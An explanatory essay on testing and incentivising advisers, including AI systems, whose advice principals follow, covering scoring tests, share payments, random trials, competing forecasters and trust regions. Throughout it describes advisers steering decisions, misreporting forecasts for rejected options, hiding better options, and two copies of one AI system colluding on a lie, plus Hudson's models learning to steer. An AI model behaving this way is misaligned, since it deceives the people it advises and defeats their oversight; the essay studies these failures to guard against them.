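In Babichenko's model, a decision-maker chooses an option each time, and an adviser says which option it would have chosen. An AI system whose advice the principal always follows corresponds to the model's decision-maker, because its recommendation determines which option is chosen. A rival source of advice, which the principal hears but doesn't follow, corresponds to the model's adviser. Here, as before, "the adviser" means the system the principal follows, and "the rival" means the other source.

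Either the adviser or its rival knows everything the other knows, plus something that would sometimes lead to a better choice. The principal wants to find out which one knows more. Over as many decisions as it likes, the principal sees what the adviser chose, what the rival recommended and how the adviser's choice turned out.

The model is about which adviser is better informed, not which is honest, so an adviser that knows more than its rival and uses that knowledge to steer the principal ought to win the comparison.

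Babichenko first supposes that both parties simply recommend whatever they think best. In his example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or 1, so the risky option is better whenever its chance of paying 3 is above one half. The principal's record looks like this:

| Adviser's choice | Rival's recommendation | Outcome | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 2 | 1/3 |
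| Safe | Risky | 2 | 1/3 |
| Risky | Risky | 3 | 4/15 |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | 1/15 |

Two opposite states of knowledge produce exactly these figures. They differ in the true chance that the risky option would pay 3, as judged by whichever party knows more:

| What the two parties say | Chance of 3 if the rival knows more | Chance of 3 if the adviser knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 0 | 2/5 |
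| Adviser says safe, rival says risky | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Both say risky | 4/5 | 4/5 |

If the rival knows more, the adviser believes the chance is 2/5 whenever it chooses the safe option. That belief is right on average, but the chance is zero in half of those decisions and 4/5 in the other half, and only the rival can tell them apart. If the adviser knows more, the rival believes the chance is 3/5 whenever it recommends the risky option, and only the adviser can tell whether the chance is 2/5 or 4/5.

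The adviser's choices yield 2.2 on average in either case. Following the rival would have yielded 2.4 if the rival knows more, and about 2.13 if the adviser does. Whether the principal should switch depends on what the risky option would have yielded in the one-third of decisions where the two disagreed, but the principal always took the safe option in those. A record of fifteen million decisions would only give the principal more exact estimates of the same four fractions.

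A dishonest adviser could produce the same record, though Babichenko doesn't discuss that case. Suppose the adviser knows everything the rival knows, but chooses the safe option in the disputed decisions because doing so earns it a commission. The principal loses 0.2 per decision, as it would with an ignorant adviser, and the four fractions don't change.

### A matching game

The principal can learn more if both parties care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, in which the principal scores each decision based on the adviser's choice, the rival's recommendation and the observed outcome. The adviser wins if the long-run average score is positive, and the rival wins if it is negative. The principal decides in advance who wins a tie.

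According to his Theorem 1, such a test can identify the better-informed party if both commit at the same time. With two options, the adviser gains its choice's payoff if the rival recommended the same option and loses that amount if the rival recommended the other. The adviser therefore tries to match the rival, while the rival tries to avoid a match, and the adviser wins ties.

Say that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, and that both parties know which is which. The adviser's score is then:

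| | Rival recommends the 9 | Rival recommends the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser chooses the 9 | +9 | −9 |
| Adviser chooses the 1 | −1 | +1 |

If the adviser always chose the 9, the rival would always recommend the 1, and the adviser would lose 9 every time. The adviser protects itself by choosing the 9 at random one time in ten. If the rival recommends the 9, the adviser then averages 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the rival recommends the 1, the two terms change sign, so the average is still 0. At any other frequency, one of the rival's two recommendations would give the adviser a negative average.

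Now suppose each option is equally likely to be the 9 and only the rival knows which one is. The adviser can't choose the 9 one time in ten, because it doesn't know where the 9 is. If it tosses a coin, the rival can recommend the 1 every time, and the adviser's average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4. No other way of choosing guarantees the adviser more. If only the adviser knows, it can choose the 9 one time in ten and guarantee an average of zero, which is enough to win because ties go to the adviser.

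In general, the adviser has to choose each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value. It can do this reliably only if it knows as much about those values as the rival does. The test also works with more than two options, but matches are harder, so the principal has to reduce the penalty for a mismatch. The options can also change from one decision to the next.

But a small advantage in knowledge may take a very long time to show. Babichenko gives a version of the test that ends after a fixed number of decisions. His proof that the better-informed rival wins applies only if there are at least 16/δ⁴ decisions, where δ is the average lead in score that the rival can be sure of. With the lead of 4 in the example this is no obstacle, but a lead of 0.1 requires 160,000 decisions. A different cut-off could reduce that number, but a company choosing one big investment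 a decade would still never make enough decisions.

### What the test does to the decisions

The matching game also produces bad advice. With payments of 9 and 1, an adviser that is playing to win takes the better option only one time in ten, so the principal receives 1.8 on average, compared with 5 from tossing a coin and 9 from always taking the better option. The adviser knows which option is better and has no stake in the other, and it chooses badly only because it would otherwise lose the contest. Asking the rival doesn't help, because the rival's safest strategy is to recommend each option half the time, whatever they are worth.

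Theorem 2 shows that a cleverer scoring test would not avoid this conflict. With two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee the principal more than half of what the adviser could have earned for it by choosing well. Half is a very low standard, because all payments in the model are positive and a principal who tossed a coin would always get at least that much.

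The proof relies on a gamble with an enormous prize. Suppose the safe option pays 100, and the risky one pays either 1,000,000 or 1. The adviser should take the risky option if the chance of the million is 1 in 100, because the gamble is then worth about 10,000 on average, but should take the safe 100 if there is no chance of the million. The score can depend only on what happens, and the risky option nearly always pays 1 in both cases, so an adviser trying to maximize its score will treat the two cases almost alike.

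The principal can't separate them by adding a huge bonus for the million. The adviser could then win the contest by taking gambles that both parties knew to be good, even if it knew no more than the rival.

If the adviser takes the worthwhile gamble at least half the time, it must also take the hopeless one at least 49.7 per cent of the time, and the principal averages at most 51 instead of 100. If the adviser takes the worthwhile gamble less than half the time, the principal loses about half of the 10,000.

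Theorem 2 is about the worst case, and a particular principal may do much better. Babichenko also acknowledges that assuming the parties care only about winning is extreme. An adviser that got a share of each payment would have some reason to choose the 9 more often, although the test might then be less reliable.

### When one party hears the other first

The matching game fails if either party hears the other's recommendation before committing to its own, because that party can then win every time without knowing anything. The rival can do so by recommending a different option, and the adviser by copying the rival.

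According to Theorem 3, no other scoring test solves the problem in general. Deciding who was right means comparing the values of two uncertain options, but the score can depend on the outcome of only one of them. This limitation affects second opinions, because people usually ask for one after hearing the first. Babichenko considers this order more natural in politics too, since an opposition usually responds to the government's decisions.

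The problem is easier when one option, like project A, has a known payment, because the principal then has to learn about only one uncertain option. A scoring test can then work if the rival speaks first. The score is zero when the adviser takes the safe option. When the adviser takes the risky option, the score depends on how the rival's recommendation turned out. For example, if the safe option pays 2 and the risky one pays 1, the adviser gains 1 if the rival recommended the risky option and loses 1 if the rival recommended the safe one. The rival wins ties, so a better-informed rival can win by always giving good advice.

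A better-informed adviser wins by taking the risky option whenever the rival is wrong about it. This helps the principal when the rival has advised against a good gamble. But if the rival has recommended a gamble that the adviser knows will yield 1, the adviser takes it to expose the mistake, and the principal gets 1 instead of the 2 from the safe option. If the rival rightly recommends a gamble, the adviser takes the safe option to avoid giving the rival credit.

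If the adviser speaks first, even this test fails. The adviser can always recommend the safe option, A, and no scoring test of this kind lets its rival show that the risky option would have done better, however much the rival knows.

More complicated tests don't fully avoid this problem either. Babichenko proves that if the adviser speaks first, no test for which the contest has an equilibrium can both identify the better-informed party and leave the adviser free to make the best choice every time. Suppose the risky option pays 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, the safe option always pays 2, and the adviser's evidence is right three times in four. The adviser takes the risky option half the time, and three quarters of those gambles pay 3. When it takes the safe option, the risky one would have paid 3 a quarter of the time.

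A rival that could foresee those missed successes would object to a quarter of the adviser's safe choices. Its record would be the same as that of a rival that knows nothing and objects to a quarter of them at random, because nobody finds out which objections were right.

### Rarer tests and swapped roles

Babichenko shows that the principal can avoid most of the damage from the matching game by playing it only occasionally. In his Proposition 3, the principal plays it for decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewards the adviser for good results in all the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 decisions are tests, so if the stakes are similar throughout, bad choices in the tests can lose no more than about 1 per cent of the attainable value.

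To reward good results, the principal has to let them influence who wins, so there is a small chance that the wrong party will win. Both parties must still commit at the same time on the test decisions. The principal also has to wait much longer for an answer. If it needed 160,000 tests, this schedule would take 25.6 billion decisions, compared with 16 million if it tested every hundredth decision.

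Another solution is for the principal to follow the adviser on some decisions and the rival on others, compare their average results, and keep whichever is better. Both then have a reason to recommend good options. In the example where the adviser's choices averaged 2.2, the principal would learn whether the rival's averaged 2.4 or 2.13.

If the rival knows more, the principal would need to follow each of them for about 160 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between them by the usual statistical standard. If the adviser knows more, the gap is smaller, and the principal would need about 1,700 decisions each for the same chance. The principal should also assign the decisions at random so that neither gets the easier cases.

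Swapping roles can expose a steering adviser as well as an ignorant one, because the principal then sees the results of the other recommendations. But it can't reveal an option like C if neither of them ever mentions it.

A principal with many similar cases may be able to use existing records to compare the outcomes of different decisions. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 50, of whom 5 miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 20 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the court can estimate that about 15 of the 30 additional people released, whom the strict judge would have kept in jail, missed their court date.

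The calculation fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, rather than differing only in strictness. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out assumptions under which the records of doctors, judges and managers can reveal systematic prediction mistakes.

The principal could also detect a problem without a rival if it knew how well an informed adviser should do. If it knew that good advice should average 2.4, it could conclude from a long record averaging 2.2 that something was wrong. The principal still couldn't tell whether the adviser was ignorant or was steering it.

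### Forecasts for the option taken

The parties in these tests communicate only by naming options. Babichenko suggests also asking both parties to forecast the outcome of the option the adviser takes, and choosing the party whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. This contest is zero-sum, since only one party can win, but the principal can check every forecast that is scored.

In the example with the four fractions, this would help if the adviser knows more. When the adviser takes the risky option, it knows that the chance of receiving 3 is 4/5, so it forecasts 2.6. The rival believes the chance is 3/5 and forecasts 2.2. Their expected squared errors are 0.64 and 0.80, so the adviser will pull ahead. (A rival that knows how the adviser makes its decisions could avoid this by waiting to hear that the adviser has taken the risky option, inferring that the chance must be 4/5,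 and forecasting 2.6 as well.)

If the rival knows more, both forecast 2 for the safe option and 2.6 for the risky one, so they tie. The rival's extra knowledge concerns the risky option only when the adviser turns it down. Extra knowledge can make the rival's forecasts more accurate only if it is about an option the adviser takes, so Babichenko's argument that the better-informed party would win because squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule does not hold here.

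The contest can also give an adviser that wants to win a reason to choose options it understands better than its rival does, whether or not they are the best. Babichenko would counter this by giving the principal's results a small influence on who wins.

Even a clear win shows only that the adviser knows more about the options the principal took. Suppose the adviser in the three-project case forecasts 60 for A, and an honest rival that knows less about A forecasts 70. The principal takes A every time, and the adviser's squared error is zero while the rival's is 100. The adviser deserves to win because it does know more about A. But it has also told the principal that B is worth 50 when it knows that B is worth 80, and earning trust on claims people can check may make it easier for an adviser to mislead them about other options.

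## Remedies and what each costs

Even when a principal can't tell from the record whether its adviser is misleading it, it can remove some of the adviser's incentives to mislead. It can change how it rewards the adviser, occasionally try an option it would otherwise reject, or bring in a second forecaster. If it doubts these measures will make the adviser honest, it can limit how much the advice influences its decisions.

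### Selling the adviser shares in the project

An adviser that gets 1 per cent of whatever the chosen project pays wants the principal to take C, but doesn't care whether its forecast is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how the principal can also get an honest forecast of the project's expected value. The principal sells the adviser shares in the project at a price that rises as it buys more, instead of giving it a fixed number. The adviser stops buying when the next share would cost more than it expects the share to pay, so the principal can work out from the number bought what the adviser thinks the project is worth.

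Suppose each share pays one ten-thousandth of what the project pays. The price starts at zero and rises smoothly, so that an adviser with 60 shares can buy the next one for a ten-thousandth of 60, and an adviser with 80 shares can buy the next for a ten-thousandth of 80. The adviser's best purchases are then:

| Project it recommends | Shares it buys | What it pays for them | What it expects them to pay | Expected profit |
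|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 80 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| C | 95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The adviser does best by recommending C and buying 95 shares. If it recommended C but bought only 60, as if C were worth 60, its expected profit would fall to 0.39.

An adviser scored by squared error avoids B because B's payments vary so much. The share scheme also includes the squared error, but it doesn't have this fault. The adviser's profit is proportional to the project's squared payment minus the forecast's squared error. More variable payments increase the averages of both terms by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

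Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every payment scheme that gives the adviser no reason to recommend a worse option amounts to giving or selling it shares. The price list must be the same for every project. If the principal sold shares in A at a discount, the adviser might recommend A to get the discount. The adviser also can't hold a negative number of shares, because it would then profit when the project failed, as the adviser in the solar market did. Such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value, so the principal can't tell from the number of shares the adviser buys whether C pays 95 for certain or 100 most of the time.

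Shares stop an adviser that cares only about its pay from exploiting unseen outcomes in any of the three ways. It has no reason to favour A for being predictable, to talk the principal out of B when B is the best project, or to keep quiet about C. It can still say what it likes about the projects it doesn't recommend, as long as the principal follows its recommendation. This could matter if C falls through and the principal turns to the adviser's old forecasts for A and B.

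The scheme assumes that the adviser cares only about its average profit. An adviser that recommends C has a 5 per cent chance of losing the 0.45 it paid, whereas one that recommends A is certain to gain 0.18. These amounts are tiny, but a consultant with a large stake in one investment might well choose the certain gain, and the principal's advice would again be biased towards predictable projects.

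Shares also pay the adviser according to the result the principal measures. In the factory example, an adviser with 1 per cent of this year's result would get 0.90 for recommending the maintenance cut and 0.70 for advising against it, whatever the repairs cost later. Hudson objects that the principal has to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult, and that the scheme can fail when an outcome changes what the principal values or how honestly it can report its values. For example, an adviser paid according to the principal's satisfaction would gain from an option that left the principal easier to please.

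Shares have another drawback when there are several advisers. In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money in proportion to how much they correct the price, and a trader who agrees with the price earns nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a principal using shares can't reward advisers this way, and may have to pay an adviser whose information made no difference to the decision. They suggest allocating the shares before anyone knows what the information is, and giving more to advisers whose information the principal expects to be more useful.

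### Adding a bonus for success

If the principal cares only whether a project succeeds or fails, a simpler rule from Othman and Sandholm gives it a full forecast for the option it takes. The adviser reports a chance of success p for each option, the principal takes the option with the highest, and the adviser receives

1 − (1 − p)² if the option succeeds, and −p² if it fails

This is the quadratic penalty with a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser's average reward is

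p × (2p − p²) − (1 − p) × p² = p²

so it earns more when the principal takes an option with a better chance. If the adviser reports r when the true chance is p, its average falls to p² − (r − p)².

In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, an honest adviser earns 0.25 on average. If it understates the better option's chance enough that the principal takes the worse one, it earns only 0.0625. The same lie was profitable under the logarithmic rule. If it exaggerates the worse option's chance to 0.6, it loses 0.06 on average.

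The rule is another way of selling shares, since the adviser in effect pays p² for 2p shares that each pay 1 if the option succeeds. Options that can only succeed or fail are a special case because the chance of success is also the expected value, so learning either gives the principal the whole forecast.

The size of the bonus relative to the penalty matters. Damani and colleagues trained a language model with this bonus and penalty, and it stayed accurate. Tan and colleagues doubled only the penalty, which lowers the average reward for an honest attempt from p² to 2p² − p. Their model gave up on many of the hard questions.

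The principal also has to decide what counts as success, and a careless definition can bring back the original problem. If any payment of at least 50 is a success, A is certain to succeed, so recommending it earns the adviser 1, compared with 0.90 for C and 0.64 for B. If only a payment of 100 is a success, recommending A earns the adviser nothing, and the adviser recommends C. The first definition suits a principal who needs 50 to pay a debt, but not one who wants as much money as possible.

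### Trying a rejected option now and then

The principal has to sometimes take options it would otherwise reject to make the adviser's forecasts for them trustworthy, and neither of these schemes achieves that on its own. Chen and colleagues compare the method to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance, so that each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

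Suppose the principal knows about A and B, takes whichever has the better forecast 95 per cent of the time, and takes the other 5 per cent of the time. When it takes the one with the worse forecast, it multiplies the adviser's squared error by 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. (It divides the error for the other project by 0.95, which changes it only slightly.)

Suppose the adviser forecasts 50 for B, so the principal usually takes A. One time in twenty, the principal takes B anyway. B pays 100 or nothing, so the forecast is off by 50, and the squared error of 2,500 is multiplied by 20 to give a penalty of 50,000. Averaged over all decisions, the adviser's penalty for B is 2,500, the same as if the principal had taken B every time. An honest forecast of 80 would have reduced it to 1,600. The adviser can't improve its score by steering the principal towards A either, because its average score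 now gives both forecasts equal weight, whichever project the principal prefers.

An honest adviser leads the principal to B, so 5 per cent of the time the principal takes A and gives up 20 in expected value. That costs it 1 per decision on average. It can reduce this cost by testing less often, but the penalties grow:

| Chance of taking the project with the worse forecast | Average cost per decision with an honest adviser | Weight on the score | Penalty if a test catches the forecast of 50 for B |
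|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.2 | 100 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2,500,000 |

In theory the penalties in all three rows deter lying equally well, but an adviser that can't pay a penalty of 2.5 million won't be deterred by the full amount. The person running a decision market can also face very large payouts. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that passes this risk to a third party, who presumably wants a fee for bearing it.

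Rare tests are a particular problem for AI systems that learn from rewards, since a system can't learn from a test that never happened. Hudson points out that when the chance of a test is very small, training requires very large amounts of data. The method looks more practical where choices are frequent and bad ones do little harm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a group of learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. They report that the agents can learn to solve the problem when scored by rules of this kind, though bad choices in the simulation harmed no one.

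### Options that nobody would test

Every option needs some chance of being chosen, even the terrible ones. If one option would bankrupt a firm and cost it 1,000,000, even a 0.1 per cent chance of taking it costs the firm 1,000 per decision on average.

The firm could promise to take that chance, but few people would believe it. If the random draw ever landed on bankruptcy, the directors would ignore it, and their shareholders would approve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is "possibly noncredible" when the principal has learned that an option is undesirable.

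An adviser that expects the directors to back out can exploit this by saying that B, a sound project, would bankrupt the firm. The firm then refuses to test B, so the adviser escapes the penalty. A smaller lie, such as saying that B was worth 50, might have been caught.

According to Chen and colleagues, the principal can read the forecasts before giving each option any chance it likes, provided no chance is zero and the advisers believe it will go through with the random choice. It can therefore give bad options a very small chance, but even a small chance of bankruptcy is hard to accept. Random choice is better suited to decisions where the principal knows from its own experience that no option could do much harm, such as choosing between two web page layouts.

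### Setting two forecasters against each other

In Hudson's remedy, the principal asks two forecasters about every option. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy on the option taken minus the other's, so the contest is zero-sum. If the two disagree about an option, the principal believes the more favourable forecast. It then takes the option that looks best. The remedy doesn't require the principal to take bad options or to put a value on every outcome.

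Hudson gives the example of a hospital ward where a certain type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20 per cent. A single forecaster scored on accuracy would rather predict deaths at 90 per cent than at 20, because 90 is closer to certainty. So it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital withholds the care, and nine in ten patients die, as forecast. A rival forecaster could report the true 20 per cent. The hospital would believe the more hopeful figure and provide the care, and the first forecaster would score much worse than its rival.

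The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose both forecasters know the true values and the principal scores them by squared error. The table shows what happens when they start with the same forecasts and one of them considers changing its own:

| Forecasts they start with | Project taken | What one forecaster could do instead | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 50 | A | Forecast 80 for B, so that the principal takes B | 900 |
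| A 85, B 80 | A | Forecast 60 for A, while the principal still believes its rival's 85 | 625 |
| A 60, B 80 (honest) | B | Nothing that would help | None |

In the first row, both forecasters have disparaged B, and either can gain by telling the truth. In the second, both have exaggerated A, and either can let the other take the blame, so neither situation is stable. Neither forecaster benefits from a more predictable project, because a project that is hard to predict lowers both scores equally. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its report, the principal takes the best option and both forecast it honestly.

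The forecasts for rejected options are less reliable. A forecaster that tells the truth about B loses nothing by giving a wrong figure for A, provided the error is small enough. If it said that A was worth 30 when the true value was 60, its rival could claim 81, and the principal would take A. The rival's squared error would be 441 and the first forecaster's 900. This threat keeps the forecast for A between 40 and 80, within 20 of the truth, because A is worth 20 less than B. The closer a rejected project is to B in value, the more accurate its forecast must be.

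Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every option. The principal takes an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. If both are honest, there are no disagreements, so the principal takes the best option. But if the forecasters make even small errors, they will disagree about everything, and the principal will choose options without regard to their value.

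Combining the contest with some random choice is a safer way to get honest forecasts for more options. A single adviser could avoid a test of option B by calling it disastrous, but in the contest a rival would gain by contradicting that forecast. Hudson shows that the principal then needs to randomise only among options it would be willing to try if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a real disaster.

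### When one forecaster knows more, or both agree to lie

Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the true odds. Suppose instead that both know C is worth 95, but only one knows that B is worth 80, and the other thinks B is worth 50. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the principal takes C and the forecasters tie. If it claims that B is worth 96, the principal takes B and loses 15 in expected value. The better-informed forecaster is then off by 16 and its rival by 30, so it wins by 30² − 16² = 644. As in the decision markets described earlier, a forecaster has an incentive to steer the principal towards whichever option the others have misjudged most.

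The principal could make the forecasters' knowledge more equal by using two copies of the same AI system, but similar forecasters may find it easier to collude. Their scores always add up to zero, so they lose nothing in total if both disparage B in the same way. If both would benefit even slightly from the principal taking A, they have a reason to agree on the lie.

Such an agreement is fragile if the two forecasters meet only once, because either could gain 900 by breaking it. It is easier to sustain if they expect to work together on many decisions. Two copies of one system might collude without communicating, since each could expect the other to reason as it does. Choosing more similar forecasters therefore reduces the risk of unequal knowledge but increases the risk of collusion, and the principal has to weigh one against the other.

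Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that creates these incentives has this zero-sum form. Developers who want these incentives will probably have to build the contest deliberately, because ordinary training for accuracy is unlikely to produce it.

### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the contest in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true chance of each outcome under each action. The simulated principal had random preferences and chose partly at random, favouring the actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting models learn from how their forecasts changed the principal's choice, so that they could learn to steer it.

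One group of models was trained only to be accurate about the action taken, and it became the most accurate of all on that measure. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first but then dropped sharply, at which point the principal's results stopped improving. Anyone looking only at the record of actions taken would have concluded that these models were the best forecasters.

The other models competed either against an exact copy of themselves or against a slightly different version, which Hudson created by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both kinds of contest, the forecasts for all the actions kept improving, and so did the principal's results. The differences from the first group were statistically significant.

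In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the incentive. Competing against a slightly different version reduced it faster and gave the principal better results than removing the incentive did. Hudson speculates that small differences in the forecasts help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action chosen.

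This is encouraging evidence that the contest works with trained systems as well as in theory. But it comes from a toy world, and the two forecasters in each contest were nearly identical, so it is weak evidence about what happens when one knows much more than the other. The principal's random choices may also have helped to keep the models honest, although Hudson found no major change when the principal could choose only from the better half of the actions. Hudson suggests trying the method next in more complex settings with real data.

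### Limiting how far advice can move a decision

The remedies so far try to make the adviser honest. A principal can instead assume that the adviser may be hostile and limit the damage. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out how to do this when the adviser tells the truth with some known probability and otherwise says whatever would hurt the principal most.

They find that the best rule is a "trust region", a range of reports that the principal takes at face value. When a report falls outside it, the principal acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief inside it, where closeness depends on how much the difference matters to the principal's decision. The principal should be more suspicious of extreme claims because a liar gains most from them.

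For example, suppose a project will either succeed or fail, and the principal thinks the chances are even. It decides how much of its budget to commit, from 0 to 1, and its loss is the squared difference between that share and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it considers every value equally likely for the adviser's honest estimate, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give these ranges:

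| Chance that the adviser is honest | Reported chances of success taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent or less | None, so the principal ignores the adviser |
| 75 per cent | 36 to 64 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 24 to 76 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 8 to 92 per cent |

If the adviser is honest with 90 per cent probability and reports a 95 per cent chance of success, the principal should act as if it had reported 76 per cent. This discount protects the principal against a lie but wastes some of what an honest adviser knows. The waste is greatest when an honest adviser is nearly certain, which is when its advice would be most useful.

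The rule can't be this gradual when the principal has only two options and no information of its own. Suppose the choice is between A and B, and the adviser knows whether B will succeed. If the principal always follows an honest adviser, it averages 92, because it takes B only when B will yield 100 and otherwise gets 60 from A. If it always follows a hostile one, it averages 48. If it ignores the adviser and takes B, it averages 80. It should therefore always follow the advice if the adviser is more than about 73 per cent likely to be honest, and otherwise always ignore it.

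Even a dubious adviser can be useful when there are many possibilities. Suppose there is ore under one of ten sites, all equally likely, and the adviser knows which. If the adviser is only 20 per cent likely to be honest, the site it names has a 20 per cent chance of being the right one, twice as high as before. Dworczak and Smolin prove that if any new information would improve the principal's decision on average, advice is worth having whenever the probability of honesty is above one half. In some cases it need only exceed one divided by the number of possibilities. A principal with only two options, as in the choice between A and B, may need a higher probability of honesty, because a little information often leaves the best choice unchanged.

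Unlike random choice, this remedy doesn't require the principal to make a promise it might break, because some belief about how a hostile adviser would lie always makes following the rule sensible at the time. Dworczak and Smolin prove this for cases with finitely many possible reports and possible pieces of private information the principal might hold. They also find that the principal should never share its private information with the adviser, since a hostile adviser could use it to choose a more damaging lie.

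The main weakness is that the principal needs to know how likely the adviser is to be honest. It can't learn this from a long record of accurate forecasts about the options it took if a dishonest adviser would have produced the same record. A principal that puts the probability at 99 per cent instead of the correct 75 will accept far more extreme claims than it should.

### Advisers that want more than their reward

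The first four remedies work by changing the adviser's score or pay, so a strong enough interest in a particular option can outweigh them. In the two-outcome example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, the adviser loses 0.1875 points on average by getting the principal to take the worse option. It will do so if a commission on that option is worth more to it than those points. Shares have the same weakness. The principal can offer a larger share or, if it knows the size of the commission, deduct it from the adviser's pay.

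Random choice at least penalises the adviser for errors in both forecasts. Without it, an adviser could say anything about a rejected option without penalty, so a commission of a penny was enough to make lying worthwhile. With it, the smallest lie that makes A look as good as B is to forecast 70 for both, which adds 100 to the expected squared error for each project, or 200 in total. If B were worth only 4 more than A, the smallest such lie would add just 8. A small commission will therefore still influence choices between projects of similar value, where the principal has little to lose, but it will no longer be enough to make the adviser hide a large difference.

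The contest between forecasters can still work if one forecaster has an interest in A, because an honest rival will report B's true value and the principal will believe it. It can fail if both have the same interest. Hiring forecasters from different companies would help, unless both companies earn commission from the seller of A.

The protection a trust region gives doesn't depend on what the adviser wants, because it was designed for an adviser that would do anything to harm the principal. But it doesn't make the adviser honest. A dishonest adviser can still move the principal's beliefs to the edge of the region, which may be enough to change the principal's choice when two projects are close in value.

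A further difficulty with AI systems is that developers usually reward them during training rather than paying them for each piece of advice. A well-designed reward helps only if the system learns to act as if it wanted that reward, and still does so when it advises real people. If it has learned some other aim, giving it shares in the project may have no effect.

### Options only the adviser knows about

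Shares and the success bonus both give the adviser a reason to mention C, but not necessarily enough reason to look for it. With a 1 per cent share, persuading the principal to take C instead of B is worth 0.15 to the adviser. If finding C requires a survey that costs the adviser 2, it won't do the survey unless its share is more than 13 per cent, even if it is sure the survey will succeed. It may be cheaper for the principal to pay for the survey directly.

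Random choice can't test a forecast for an option that isn't on the list, and it can discourage the adviser from adding one. The adviser's average penalty is now the sum of its penalties for all the listed projects, so adding C would increase it by 475. The principal could offer a fixed payment of, say, 2,000 for each listed project, less the penalty. The adviser would then gain 1,525 by adding C but the full 2,000 by adding a worthless project whose outcome was certain, so it would have a reason to fill the list with such projects.

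In the contest, a forecaster gains by bringing up a project that it understands better than its rival does. That project might be C, or it might be a poor one that the rival has never studied. Hudson does suggest a way to search many options. The principal splits the options into two groups, asks for forecasts for each, keeps the better group, and repeats until one option is left. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. Someone choosing lunch could compare types of food, then restaurants, then dishes.

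This could lead the principal to a project it had never heard of, as long as the project belonged to a group the principal could describe. A principal that knows only about A and B could ask what it would get from the best project outside those two. If both forecasters know about C and one says 70, the other can win by saying 95. But if neither has heard of C, or if they have agreed to hide it, the principal won't find it.

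A trust region doesn't protect against omissions, because an adviser that says nothing about C gives the principal no claim to discount. It can also make the principal miss C when the adviser is honest. A principal that refuses to believe any unfamiliar project is worth more than 75 will stay with B, which it knows is worth 80, however truthfully the adviser describes C.
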